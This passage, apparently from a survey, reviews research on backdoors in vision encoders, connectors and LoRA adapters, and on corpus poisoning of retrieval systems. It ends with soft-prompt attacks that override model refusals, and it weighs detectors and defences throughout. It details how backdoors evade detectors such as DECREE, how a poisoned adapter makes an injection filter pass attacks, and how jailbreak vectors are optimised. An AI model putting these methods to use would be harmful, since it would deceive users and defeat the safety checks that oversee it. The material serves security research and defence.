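In Liu and Zhang's tests, DECREE detected BadEncoder on both CLIP and EVA but missed BadVision on both. BadVision's scores were 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders.

BadVision evades DECREE because its training includes a similar search. Periodically, the attacker searches for a noise pattern δ that makes the embeddings of different inputs similar, penalising any resemblance between δ and the real trigger. The omitted term in the objective then trains the altered encoder E′ to respond to δ as the original encoder E does, by maximising cos(E′(x + δ), E(x + δ)). As a result, DECREE finds no unusually small pattern unless it finds the trigger itself.

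These tests cover one detector, which Liu and Zhang considered the only effective existing method that works without knowing the classes or the downstream task. Other approaches could still work. If the encoder is supposed to be an exact copy of a public one, comparing its cryptographic hash with the publisher's would expose any change to its weights. A hash does not help if the encoder is new, if the seller had a legitimate reason to modify it, or if the original publisher is the attacker.

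### Tampered connectors

A connector is smaller than the encoder or the language model, so retraining it takes little compute, and everything the language model receives about the picture passes through it. Prodhan and colleagues' FreqDoor attack trains only the connector, so a buyer who checks the encoder and the language model against their publishers' hashes would find that both match.

FreqDoor spreads its trigger across the whole image by changing how strongly certain fine or coarse patterns appear. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The attacker mixes some amplitudes from another image into the original but keeps the original's phases, which hold most of its visible structure, so the result looks nearly the same.

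The connector's training data are 60% clean examples and 40% triggered ones. For a triggered image, the target answer is an accurate description with the attacker's text inserted. An additional loss term penalises answers whose word embeddings differ from those of the target. The altered model therefore still describes the picture, and a person who skims the answer may not notice the inserted text.

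| Model | Captions, Flickr8k | Captions, COCO | Questions, VQAv2 | Questions, OK-VQA | Flickr8k after JPEG | Flickr8k after blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% | 53.2% | 8.5% |

LLaVA, which has the simplest connector of the three, was the hardest to control on COCO. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, a larger connector that selects visual features before passing them on. Its extra capacity may make a backdoor easier to learn alongside the normal task, but the models also differ in other ways. Liu and Zhang consider attacks on the Q-Former limited because many newer models no longer use one. FreqDoor's results on LLaVA show that a simple connector can also carry a backdoor.

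Prodhan and colleagues measured normal behaviour by removing the inserted text from answers about triggered images and scoring what remained. On VQAv2, BLIP-2 scored 0.5599 for these images and 0.5611 for clean ones. Both figures come from the tampered model, so they don't show how much the tampering reduced quality compared with the original connector.

Three existing detectors had mixed success at separating triggered images from clean ones. Prodhan and colleagues set each to wrongly flag about 5% of clean images. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the model's internal vectors, caught only 4% to 12% of triggered images. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between activations, caught 58% on BLIP-2, 22% on InstructBLIP and 5% on LLaVA, the last no better than chance. STRIP, which blends each input with others and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable,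 caught 60% on BLIP-2 and 51% on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA, it missed the 5% target and flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. All three detectors need triggered images, so they offer little help to a buyer checking a connector before anyone has used the trigger.

A backdoor in a connector should spread less widely than one in an encoder. A connector fits one encoder and one language model, so it can't simply be reused with a different pair, whereas an altered encoder can serve any model designed for the original. Attackers have more reason to tamper with the encoder if they want many victims, and with the connector if they want to alter as little as possible.

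### Text backdoors that an image can activate

Wang and colleagues use the term "backdoor infection" for the attack in their cat example, where a photograph activates a text backdoor. In their experiments, they first planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on text-only examples, which left the vision encoder unchanged. The attacker then looks up the trigger word's embedding τ in the token table and searches for a small change to a photograph that makes the encoder and connector output a vector resembling τ in one or more image slots.

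The attack assumes that the model reacts to τ wherever it appears in the input, including in a slot meant for an image. Wang and colleagues also give a proof that an image trigger can work as well as the text trigger. The proof makes the same assumption and also assumes that the encoder and connector can be inverted, so that every desired vector has an image that produces it. Real encoders and connectors generally cannot be inverted exactly, so the attacker has to search.

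The experiments covered 13 open models, four backdoor behaviours (including refusing harmless requests and insulting the user) and four types of text trigger. Most experiments tested the hypothesis directly by replacing some of the image vectors inside the model with trigger vectors, so no image had to produce them. The table shows how often models refused to describe ordinary photographs when trigger vectors filled 10% of the image slots. BadNet and VPI are two of the trigger types, and typing either trigger made every model listed refuse at least 99% of the time.

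| Model | BadNet backdoor, no trigger | BadNet vectors inserted | VPI vectors inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL-3 1B | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| InternVL-3 2B | 24.5% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

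The rate for the VPI backdoor without a trigger was 0% on all nine models. The hypothesis therefore holds well for some combinations of model and trigger but fails for others. Where it holds, a single vector may be enough. On both Gemma models, adding one BadNet vector to the image vectors caused a refusal at least 99% of the time.

The table leaves out five models that refused between 71.5% and 100% of the requests with no BadNet trigger present, so the attack could add little or nothing. Wang and colleagues had planted these backdoors with text alone, and adding any image sometimes disrupted them. For example, Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave hostile replies to 3.5% of clean text prompts but to 78.1% when a plain black image accompanied them, which would make the backdoor easy to discover.

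Making a real photograph produce the right vectors was harder. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and backdoor, with 100 photographs each and up to 500 search steps per photograph. They succeeded on all 100 photographs with LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B, although that model gave the target response to 16% of photographs even without a trigger. They succeeded on 83 with InternVL-3 2B, 48 with InternVL-3 1B, and 4 each with InternVL-3 8B and one of two Gemma 3 4B backdoors. They did not succeed on any photographs with the other three combinations.

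Two of those three failures involved the insult backdoors in LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Inserting trigger vectors directly activated both backdoors 100% of the time, but the search found no photograph that activated either one. The obstacle was therefore getting the encoder and connector to output a suitable vector, which fits the earlier finding that image vectors usually lie far from the rows of the token table. More search steps or a better method might still succeed, so these failures don't prove that the two models are safe.

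The search takes little compute because it calculates gradients only through the encoder and connector. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, each step took about 11 trillion operations, compared with 233 trillion for a search through the whole model, which also succeeded on all 100 photographs. Of the eight combinations, the whole-model search worked at least once on three, and the encoder-and-connector search on five.

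The attacker must know both the trigger and the weights, so they are probably whoever planted the backdoor, or perhaps someone who bought or discovered the trigger in an open model. An attacker who controls the text could type the trigger directly. An image helps when they control only a picture that the model will later process, or when a filter blocks the trigger word.

Llama 3.2 is the only model in the table that uses cross-attention, which keeps image vectors out of the text sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate attention layers. Inserting trigger vectors among the image vectors had no effect at any level tested, although the typed BadNet and VPI triggers caused a refusal every time. Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as a possible defence, but they describe their results as preliminary and warn that it may reduce performance. Cross-attention also leaves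 the text backdoor in place.

### Why merging carries a backdoor along

Wang and colleagues planted their text backdoors with LoRA adapters, which many people download and share as separate files. An adapter leaves a model's original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, where r, called the rank, is small. When W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter needs 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This small size makes adapters easy to share. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted more than 3,000 adapters for Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face. They point out that individual developers publish most adapters and no organization certifies them.

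Merging an adapter means computing W + BA once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix. Users can also merge several adapters to combine their abilities. With two adapters at full strength, an input vector x produces

W′x = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Suppose the first adapter contains a backdoor. In a simple case, A₁x is close to zero for ordinary inputs and large when the trigger is present, and B₁ turns that signal into a change that moves the model towards the attacker's output. Adding B₂A₂ cancels this change only if the second adapter produces an opposite change on the same triggered inputs, and we have no reason to expect that from an adapter trained for an unrelated task. Averaging the adapters weakens the backdoor, but also weakens the abilities the user wanted.

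The formula describes a single matrix. A real model has many layers, and each layer's addition changes the input to the next, so adapters can interfere with each other in ways the formula does not show.

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, measured some of this interference in image generators. The embedding interface in these generators lies between a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and the component that uses those vectors to draw the picture. Their attack, MasqLoRA, hides a backdoor in an adapter that appears to improve pictures of cars. With the adapter installed, the prompt "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat.

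Simply training on poisoned examples failed, with a success rate of 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, and a small adapter has trouble learning to respond to them in opposite ways. MasqLoRA instead changes the embedding of the trigger. If p is its cosine similarity with the embedding of the attacker's target and q its similarity with the embedding of the ordinary concept, the extra training loss is

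(1 − p)² + (1 + q)²

which is smallest when the trigger points in the same direction as "cat" and the opposite direction from "car". The drawing component then receives vectors that describe a cat. With this change and some extra weight on the early stages of drawing, the success rate rose to 99.8%. Setting the extra loss too high made the plain prompt "car" produce cats as well.

Lyu and colleagues then combined up to four MasqLoRA modules. The success rate of object backdoors fell from 99.8% with one module to 96.8% with two, 94.5% with three and 91.6% with four. The rate for backdoors hidden in artistic-style adapters fell further, from 81.4% to 65.5%. Pictures also matched harmless prompts less well, with scores dropping from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles.

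All the stacked modules in this test were MasqLoRA modules, so the result shows that several backdoored adapters can work together. It gives only indirect evidence about what happens when a user adds one backdoored adapter to three clean ones. Clean adapters might interfere less, since they contain no competing backdoors, or they might overwrite the changed embedding.

Attackers can also create a backdoor by merging adapters. The attack by Chen and colleagues starts with someone else's clean adapter and does not need its training data. The attacker generates examples of the adapter's task, trains a heavily poisoned version, and merges it with the original. Heavily poisoned adapters often misfire on inputs without the trigger, so the merge keeps the clean values in the parts that matter most for the normal task and uses poisoned values elsewhere. The attacker can also adjust the mixture after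 training to make the backdoor stronger or less conspicuous.

Chen and colleagues tested six public adapters for tasks such as answering medical questions and writing database queries. On four of them, the attack misfired 50% to 70% less often than earlier methods, with a similar success rate. An attacker could plausibly reach users by republishing a modified copy of a popular adapter, since the copy performs the advertised task and has the same structure as the original.

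### How little poisoned data an adapter needs

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned an adapter that turns the Qwen 2.5 1.5B language model into a filter for protecting other AI systems. The filter labels each prompt as harmless or as an injection, an attempt to smuggle instructions into a system. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The poisoned filter was meant to label an injection as harmless when this reference appeared before it.

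Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the attack work on every injection in the test set. Accuracy on unmodified test prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter with no poisoned data. With 10 poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. As the number rose from 15 to 24, average success over three training runs rose from 31% to 94%, although not at every step. Runs in the middle of this range varied widely, partly because they used different poisoned examples.

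The attack needed fewer poisoned examples on a larger model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, five examples gave a success rate of 58%, and 15 gave the maximum. A higher adapter rank also raised the success rate. With 25 examples on the smaller model, it was 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Limiting adapters to a low rank could therefore make some attacks less reliable, but it would not rule them out, and an attacker could add more examples.

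The backdoor responded to more than the exact phrase used in training. In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references with a section number triggered it 96% of the time, while references to other technical standards in the same form triggered it 17% of the time. The model had mostly learned to react to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

Other models and triggers gave different results. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same RFC trigger, reacted to almost any prefix beginning with the word "per". These prefixes worked 90% of the time, compared with 5% for others. A different trigger, a phrase about an administrator's override, worked 79% of the time on average in the smaller Qwen model and did not generalize to other kinds of prefix. Someone testing an adapter cannot assume that a backdoor will respond to inputs that a person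 would consider similar to the trigger.

### Testing adapters before installation

Lelle's behavioural test puts each of a set of candidate prefixes in front of known injections and records how often the adapter calls the injections harmless. It then computes the average rate over all prefixes and the gap between that average and the highest rate for any single prefix. A large gap suggests a narrow backdoor that responds to one prefix, while a high average suggests a broad one. One adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples had an average of 9% and a highest rate of 53%, a gap of 44 percentage points. A clean adapter's gap was 2 points.

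Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. When the 21 prefixes included RFC references, the gap and the average each separated the two groups perfectly, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the set. Without any RFC references, the gap detected 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average detected 26. Every missed adapter had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so its backdoor was unreliable. With the administrator trigger, the gap failed entirely when the prefixes did not overlap with the trigger.

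The false-alarm rate in these tests was zero only because Lelle set the thresholds just high enough to pass all four clean adapters. Even if four new clean adapters had also passed, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The thresholds also worked without adjustment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, but a platform hosting hundreds of thousands of adapters would need far more clean examples before relying on the thresholds.

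The task also made the test easier than usual, because the filter has only two answers and any injection it labels harmless is clearly an error. An adapter for a general assistant can go wrong in many ways, and a tester would have to recognise a bad answer without knowing what the attacker wanted.

A buyer can also inspect the weights without running the model. Lelle measured the size of the adapter's update to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this separated all the clean and poisoned adapters, giving an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.0. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was only 0.65, and no similar measure did better than 0.70.

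On Llama 3.2 1B, the same measure scored 0.56, though several others, such as the average size, scored 1.0. A buyer would not know in advance which one to trust. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters also missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Adapter files state their rank, so a tester could set a threshold for each rank, but would also need clean and poisoned examples for every base model.

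Wider evidence also suggests that results from one model or attack may not apply to another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning, and tested several under the same conditions. Defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. Attacks were also inconsistent. One that carries a backdoor between languages was reportedly near-perfect on larger models but failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters.

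For image generators, Lyu and colleagues propose checking how an adapter changes the similarity between the embeddings of related phrases. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings. A harmless adapter changed this similarity only slightly, while MasqLoRA reduced it sharply. The check doesn't require generating thousands of pictures, but it works only if the tested phrases include the trigger. Lyu and colleagues suggest concentrating on common words because they expect attackers to prefer them, but an attacker who knew about the check could choose a rare word. They don't report a false-alarm rate or a detection rate over many adapters.

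These methods examine adapters individually, so they could miss an attack that appears only when users combine them. Merging adapters adds their updates together, and an attacker could in principle split a harmful update between two files, neither of which misbehaves on its own. To check for this, the user would have to test the merged model, and test it again after adding another adapter.

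## Retrieval systems and the vectors that rank documents

Many retrieval systems draw on wikis, forums, web pages or customer records, so an attacker can add a document to the collection, or corpus, by publishing a page or filing a support ticket. The attacker doesn't need to supply or tamper with any component. The system's own embedding model turns the attacker's text into a vector, and that vector determines which questions retrieve the text. Researchers call this attack corpus poisoning.

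### From document to answer

In the retrieval pipeline that Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system splits each document into chunks and embeds them separately before comparing vectors. Chunks that are too long blur several subjects together, and chunks that are too short lose their meaning. After the retriever finds the chunks closest to the question, a reranker may reorder them using a finer comparison. The text of the top chunks then goes into the language model's prompt.

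Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the ranking step as

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1, …, N

where q is the question, D the collection of N documents, E the embedding model, σ a similarity function such as cosine similarity, and k the number of documents returned. The formula has no term for who wrote a document or whether it is true.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the question's vector is (1, 0). A genuine passage 30 degrees away has the vector (0.87, 0.50) and a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the question. An attacker plants a passage 15 degrees away, at (0.97, 0.26), which has a similarity of 0.97. If the system returns one passage, the generator gets only the planted one. If it returns five, the planted passage displaces the genuine passage that was fifth.

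Mu and colleagues separate two conditions for a successful attack. The planted text must rank among the top results, and it must then change the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024). They loaded OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, with the seven Harry Potter books and ten planted passages that disparaged Harry Potter. For 65% of 20 questions, at least one planted passage was among the three that reached the language model, but only 35% of the answers turned negative. Without optimisation, the same disparaging text reached the top three for 5% of questions. Only the ranking takes place in embedding space, while changing the answer depends on how the language model treats the retrieved text.

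### One question, one topic or every question

Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, leaves the attacker's message intact and adds about 100 tokens after it to move the passage's vector. The attacker has white-box access to the embedding model but cannot change its weights or read the rest of the corpus. Given a set Q of sample questions, the attacker looks for a passage p that solves

maximise E(p) · m over p, where m = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q)

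The vector m is the average of the sample questions' embeddings. A passage's average dot product with those embeddings equals its dot product with m, so the attacker has one target however many questions there are. An attacker who can plant several passages sorts the questions into clusters and aims one passage at the average embedding of each cluster.

Text is harder to optimise than an image because it changes in whole tokens. GASLITE uses gradients to find promising token substitutions and then checks their exact effect. It also rejects token sequences that would change when saved as text and tokenised again by the retriever. An earlier attack that ignored this problem sometimes did worse than copying the question into the passage.

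The main experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries, and nine embedding models. When the attacker knew the exact question, one planted passage ranked first every time, across 50 questions and all nine models. The attacker's message alone never reached the top ten, but with the question copied into it, it reached the top ten between 31% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

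A more realistic attacker knows the topic of users' questions but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, optimised passages on half of the questions about each, and tested them on the other half. Ten planted passages, or about one in 880,000, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on six of the nine models. In a simulated product search, ten passages promoting an invented phone brand reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. The iPhone appeared in the top ten for 75%, with about 115,000 passages in the corpus mentioning it or its maker.

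Targeting questions on every subject was much harder. When the attacker had 25,000 varied sample questions to learn from, a single planted passage never reached the top ten results for unseen questions. With a hundred planted passages, at least one reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen questions on most models.

A few planted passages can cover the questions about one topic because those questions lie close together, but questions about everything are too spread out. In the two-dimensional picture, if two questions are 40 degrees apart, a planted passage halfway between them is 20 degrees from each and scores 0.94. For each question, it outranks a genuine passage 30 degrees away. If the questions are 90 degrees apart, a planted passage halfway between them scores only 0.71 and ranks below the genuine passage for both.

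Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated the success rate of an ideal attacker who places vectors exactly at the cluster averages, without having to find text that produces them. For topic attacks, GASLITE achieved most of that rate. An attacker who can write vectors directly into the database would therefore gain only a little over one who must write text, if both use the same targets.

### Hubs

A hub is an item whose embedding is close to those of unusually many queries. Hubs arise naturally in high-dimensional spaces and interfere with search. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made them deliberately, mostly in systems that find pictures from written captions. They altered an ordinary photograph, within a budget of 16/255, so that its ImageBind embedding approached the average embedding of 100 random captions. In a gallery of 5,000 photographs,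 the altered one ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

The modality gap let one image do what a hundred text passages could not. In ImageBind, a photograph's cosine similarity with its own caption averaged only 0.31, while the altered photograph averaged 0.39 with all the captions, so it was typically closer to a caption than the correct photograph was. This advantage mostly disappeared when the queries were also images. In that test, with a gallery of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries but still reached the top ten for 88%. Both galleries were tiny compared with MS MARCO, and a larger one would probably contain more close genuine matches for the hub to beat.

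A hub can also target one subject. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues aimed hubs at clusters of related captions, the hubs ranked first for every caption in their target clusters but for only 8.6% of all captions. Such a hub is harder to notice because most users never see it.

### Stronger attacks and newer retrievers

GASLITE needs the embedding model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release. In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif reported in *TROPT* an attack that needs only the embeddings the company's service returns. They adapted it from a random-search method for jailbreaking language models. Ten passages aimed at questions about Harry Potter, planted among 8 million, reached the top ten for most unseen questions on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Ten GASLITE passages did the same on the open E5 model. The demonstration was small and covered only one topic, but it shows that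 keeping the weights secret does not rule out this kind of attack.

*CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less access. The attacker sees only the system's answers and the source passages it displays so that users can check them. The attacker changes words in a planted document and watches whether it moves up the list. With five planted documents per question in MS MARCO, the attack succeeded up to 90% of the time on commercial models including GPT-4o. That figure counts manipulated answers, so it depends on both how the documents rank and how they influence the answer, and it isn't comparable with GASLITE's. At five documents per question, an attacker targeting many questions would also have to plant a large number of documents.

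*SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and found that attack success generally declined as the number of competing documents grew.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested whether newer embedding models, most of them built from large language models, resist poisoning better. It used an older gradient-based attack on varied questions. The table shows how often at least one planted document reached the top 20 for unseen questions. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million documents and MS MARCO has 8.8 million.

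| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 planted | Natural Questions, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Contriever, from 2022, is the exception, and many attack papers use it. Results obtained only on Contriever are therefore weak evidence about other systems. But the low rates for the other retrievers are partly due to a weak attack and a difficult goal. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on a smaller Qwen3 embedding model, it reached the top ten for every known question, and its success on topics was about average for the models they had tested.

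Contriever's weakness probably has to do with its use of the dot product, which, unlike cosine similarity, grows with a vector's length. In the two-dimensional example, a planted vector 60 degrees from the question but twice as long scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and beats the genuine passage's 0.87. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that their attack produced unusually long vectors on dot-product models, and that a single passage reached Contriever's top ten for every question on a topic.

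Among models that use cosine similarity, those whose embeddings point in a narrow range of directions tended to be easier to attack. E5, which gives even unrelated texts a high similarity, was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, whose embeddings are more spread out. This is a correlation across a few models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open whether spreading out a given model's embeddings would make it safer.

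### Document vectors that the generator reads directly

In all these attacks, the generator receives the retrieved passages as text. Some newer designs give it vectors instead, because long passages make each answer slow and computationally demanding. *RAGOCR* (Yu, Zhong and Zou, 2026) describes several. *xRAG* (2024) passes the embedding the retriever already uses through a small network into the language model, much as a connector does for images, so that one vector stands in for the document. PISCO trains a compressor that turns each document into a fixed number of vectors. OSCAR compresses documents only after the question arrives and tailors the vectors to that question. REFRAG, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, replaces most pieces of the retrieved text with one vector each and leaves selected pieces as text.

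In an ordinary retrieval system, an operator can scan a retrieved passage for suspicious instructions and log exactly what the generator read. In *xRAG*, the operator can still read the document's text, but the generator receives the document's vector instead. If an attacker with access to the database replaces that vector and leaves the text alone, an ordinary system retrieves the document for the wrong questions but still gives the generator the original text. In *xRAG*, the replacement also changes what the generator learns from the document, and someone reading the text would find nothing wrong. The operator could check for this by embedding each document again and comparing the result with the stored vector.

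The risk depends on the design. OSCAR compresses text when the question arrives, so a filter can check the text just beforehand, and it stores no compressed vectors that an attacker could replace. An attacker would have to tamper with the compressor or supply a text that looks harmless but compresses into something harmful.

*xRAG* might even make poisoning through text alone harder. A planted passage's vector has to be close enough to the question's to rank well, and the same vector has to encode the false claim. An attacker who writes vectors directly has more freedom. In the two-dimensional example, any vector within 30 degrees of the question's would have outranked the genuine passage, and with hundreds of dimensions that leaves many directions in which to encode a message.

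So far, these dangers have been argued for but not measured. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 attack papers published up to April 2026 and describes no attack on compressed document vectors. The closest evidence comes from Kuratov and colleagues, who made a frozen language model reproduce a long passage from a single trained vector. Their vector did not also have to rank well in a retriever or resemble a compressor's output.

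### What retrieval defences stop and what they cost

Defenders can look for hubs by running many sample queries and counting how often each item comes up. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) combines this count with a measure of how many unrelated subjects each item comes up for. In two image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs each, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs. Finding all ten meant reviewing the top 20 items, half of which were harmless.

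Reviewing the top 0.1% of documents takes more work as the collection grows, and for a million ordinary MS MARCO passages it would mean reading 1,000. Habler and colleagues suggest investigating only scores above 10, since every ordinary passage they flagged scored lower and their planted hubs scored 13 to 17. But those hubs came from the small collections, so the experiment doesn't show that the threshold would catch hubs among a million passages.

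The general scan missed malicious hubs aimed at one topic. In a test with ten of these hubs and 15 harmless ones that attracted queries on all subjects, none of the malicious hubs were among the ten highest-scoring items. Restricting the sample queries to the targeted topic found all ten, but a defender who doesn't know which topic the attacker chose would have to scan topic by topic. Habler and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know about it.

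Query-bank normalisation lowers the score of any item that is close to many typical queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues found that it cut how often their general hub ranked first from 85% to zero. It also slightly improved ordinary searches, ranking the right photograph first for 49.9% of captions instead of 48.4%. But hubs aimed at a cluster of captions still ranked first for 95% of their targets. The main drawback is the computation needed to update the system's statistics whenever the collection changes. With a version more than 100 times faster, the general hub reached the top ten for 45% of captions, compared with 12% with the full version.

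A common filter for text uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage. GASLITE's added text often reads like gibberish, and in attacks on E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif could filter it out without removing any genuine passages. But when they made fluency part of the attack's objective, or shortened the added text to ten tokens, the attack kept most of its success despite the filter. Human reviewers can also miss planted documents. In *SilentRetrieval*, ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of the attack's fluent planted documents, compared with 56.7% of those from an earlier, less fluent attack.

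A limit on vector length was harder to evade. On a version of Contriever, an attack adapted to stay under the limit reached the top ten for only 9.6% of questions. The limit was set at the length of the longest genuine vector, so it removed no genuine passages. It doesn't help systems that use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

A minimum similarity score doesn't filter out planted passages, because they match the query strongly. A maximum score might catch passages aimed at a single question, whose cosine similarity with that question averaged between 0.83 and 0.97 depending on the model. But it could also remove a help page that repeats the user's question word for word, and it would probably miss passages aimed at the average of a topic. None of these studies measured the effect of a maximum score.

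Combining several retrievers should help if a passage optimised for one ranks poorly in another. Habler and colleagues note that an item built for vector search may not do well in keyword search, and Mu and colleagues report that systems combining the two are now the norm. The protection could be modest, because passages aimed at a topic often contain its vocabulary. One GASLITE passage about Harry Potter, for example, included "wizard", "Radcliffe" and "trilogy". An attacker could also optimise against two embedding models at once, as Zhang, Jha and colleagues did with images. The attacks described here mostly targeted one retriever at a time, so it is unknown how much combining retrievers would reduce their success. It would also require maintaining and searching a second index.

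Other defences are meant to limit the effect of planted documents that get through. Sui and colleagues found that retrieving more documents, so that genuine ones dilute the planted ones, reduced their attack's success rate to 40%. Filtering documents against the language model's own knowledge reduced it to 12%, but the system then answered only 76.7% of questions correctly, presumably because retrieval is most useful where the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date. Their method, which adjusts the number of documents according to the model's confidence in its memory and in the sources, blocked 78% of attacks with 95.5% accuracy. *ProGRank* (2026) cites benchmark evidence that many defences become less effective when attackers adapt to them.

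Checking where documents come from before they enter the database has received much less attention. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers whose main attack plants material before retrieval, but only four whose main defence protects the collection at that stage. Provenance checks don't depend on a planted passage looking unusual, so fluent text would not evade them. However, they are hard to apply to forums and wikis, which are designed to accept text from strangers.

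## Soft prompts and servers that accept raw embeddings

An attacker who plants a document has to find text that an embedding model will turn into a suitable vector. Someone who can place vectors directly in a language model's input skips that step, and usually finds useful vectors by training a soft prompt.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) defines a soft prompt as an L × d matrix s, where L is the number of vectors and d is the width of the model's embeddings. Training software joins s to the embeddings of example text, runs the model and compares its output with the desired answer. The gradient passes back through the model's frozen layers, and the software updates only s. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 contains 81,920 adjustable numbers.

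Finding twenty tokens of text that have the same effect is much harder. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² sequences of that length, and each token substitution is a jump from one row of the token table to another. A gradient predicts the effect of small steps well but that of jumps poorly, which is why GASLITE had to check each promising substitution. A search over vectors can take small steps and keep the result, even if it lies between the vectors for "cat" and "dog". Because every sequence of tokens is also a sequence of vectors, the best possible soft prompt is at least as effective as the best possible text of the same length.

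### Overriding a model's refusals

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this kind of training to make open models answer requests they would normally refuse. In essence, they solved

minimise (1/N) Σ L(F([eᵢ, s]), yᵢ) over s

where eᵢ holds the embeddings of the i-th forbidden request, [eᵢ, s] is that request followed by the soft prompt, F is the frozen model, yᵢ is an opening that agrees to help, and L measures how far the model's output is from yᵢ. With N = 1, the soft prompt only has to work for one request. With a larger N, the same vectors have to work for all of them. A developer training a soft prompt to summarise documents could use the same formula with different examples and targets. Schwinn and colleagues set no perturbation budget because they wanted to find the model's worst behaviour.

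Attacks on single requests took nine steps on average to produce the agreeing opening and were about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches over words. Schwinn and colleagues also trained one soft prompt on 130 forbidden requests and tested it on the rest of the collection. It succeeded 93.6% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning the same model to stop refusing, which also needed more memory.

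These rates probably overstate how often the model gave real help, because a reply counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and a model can agree to help without doing so. When Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on Llama 2 in *Embedding Poisoning* and judged the complete replies, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 74%.

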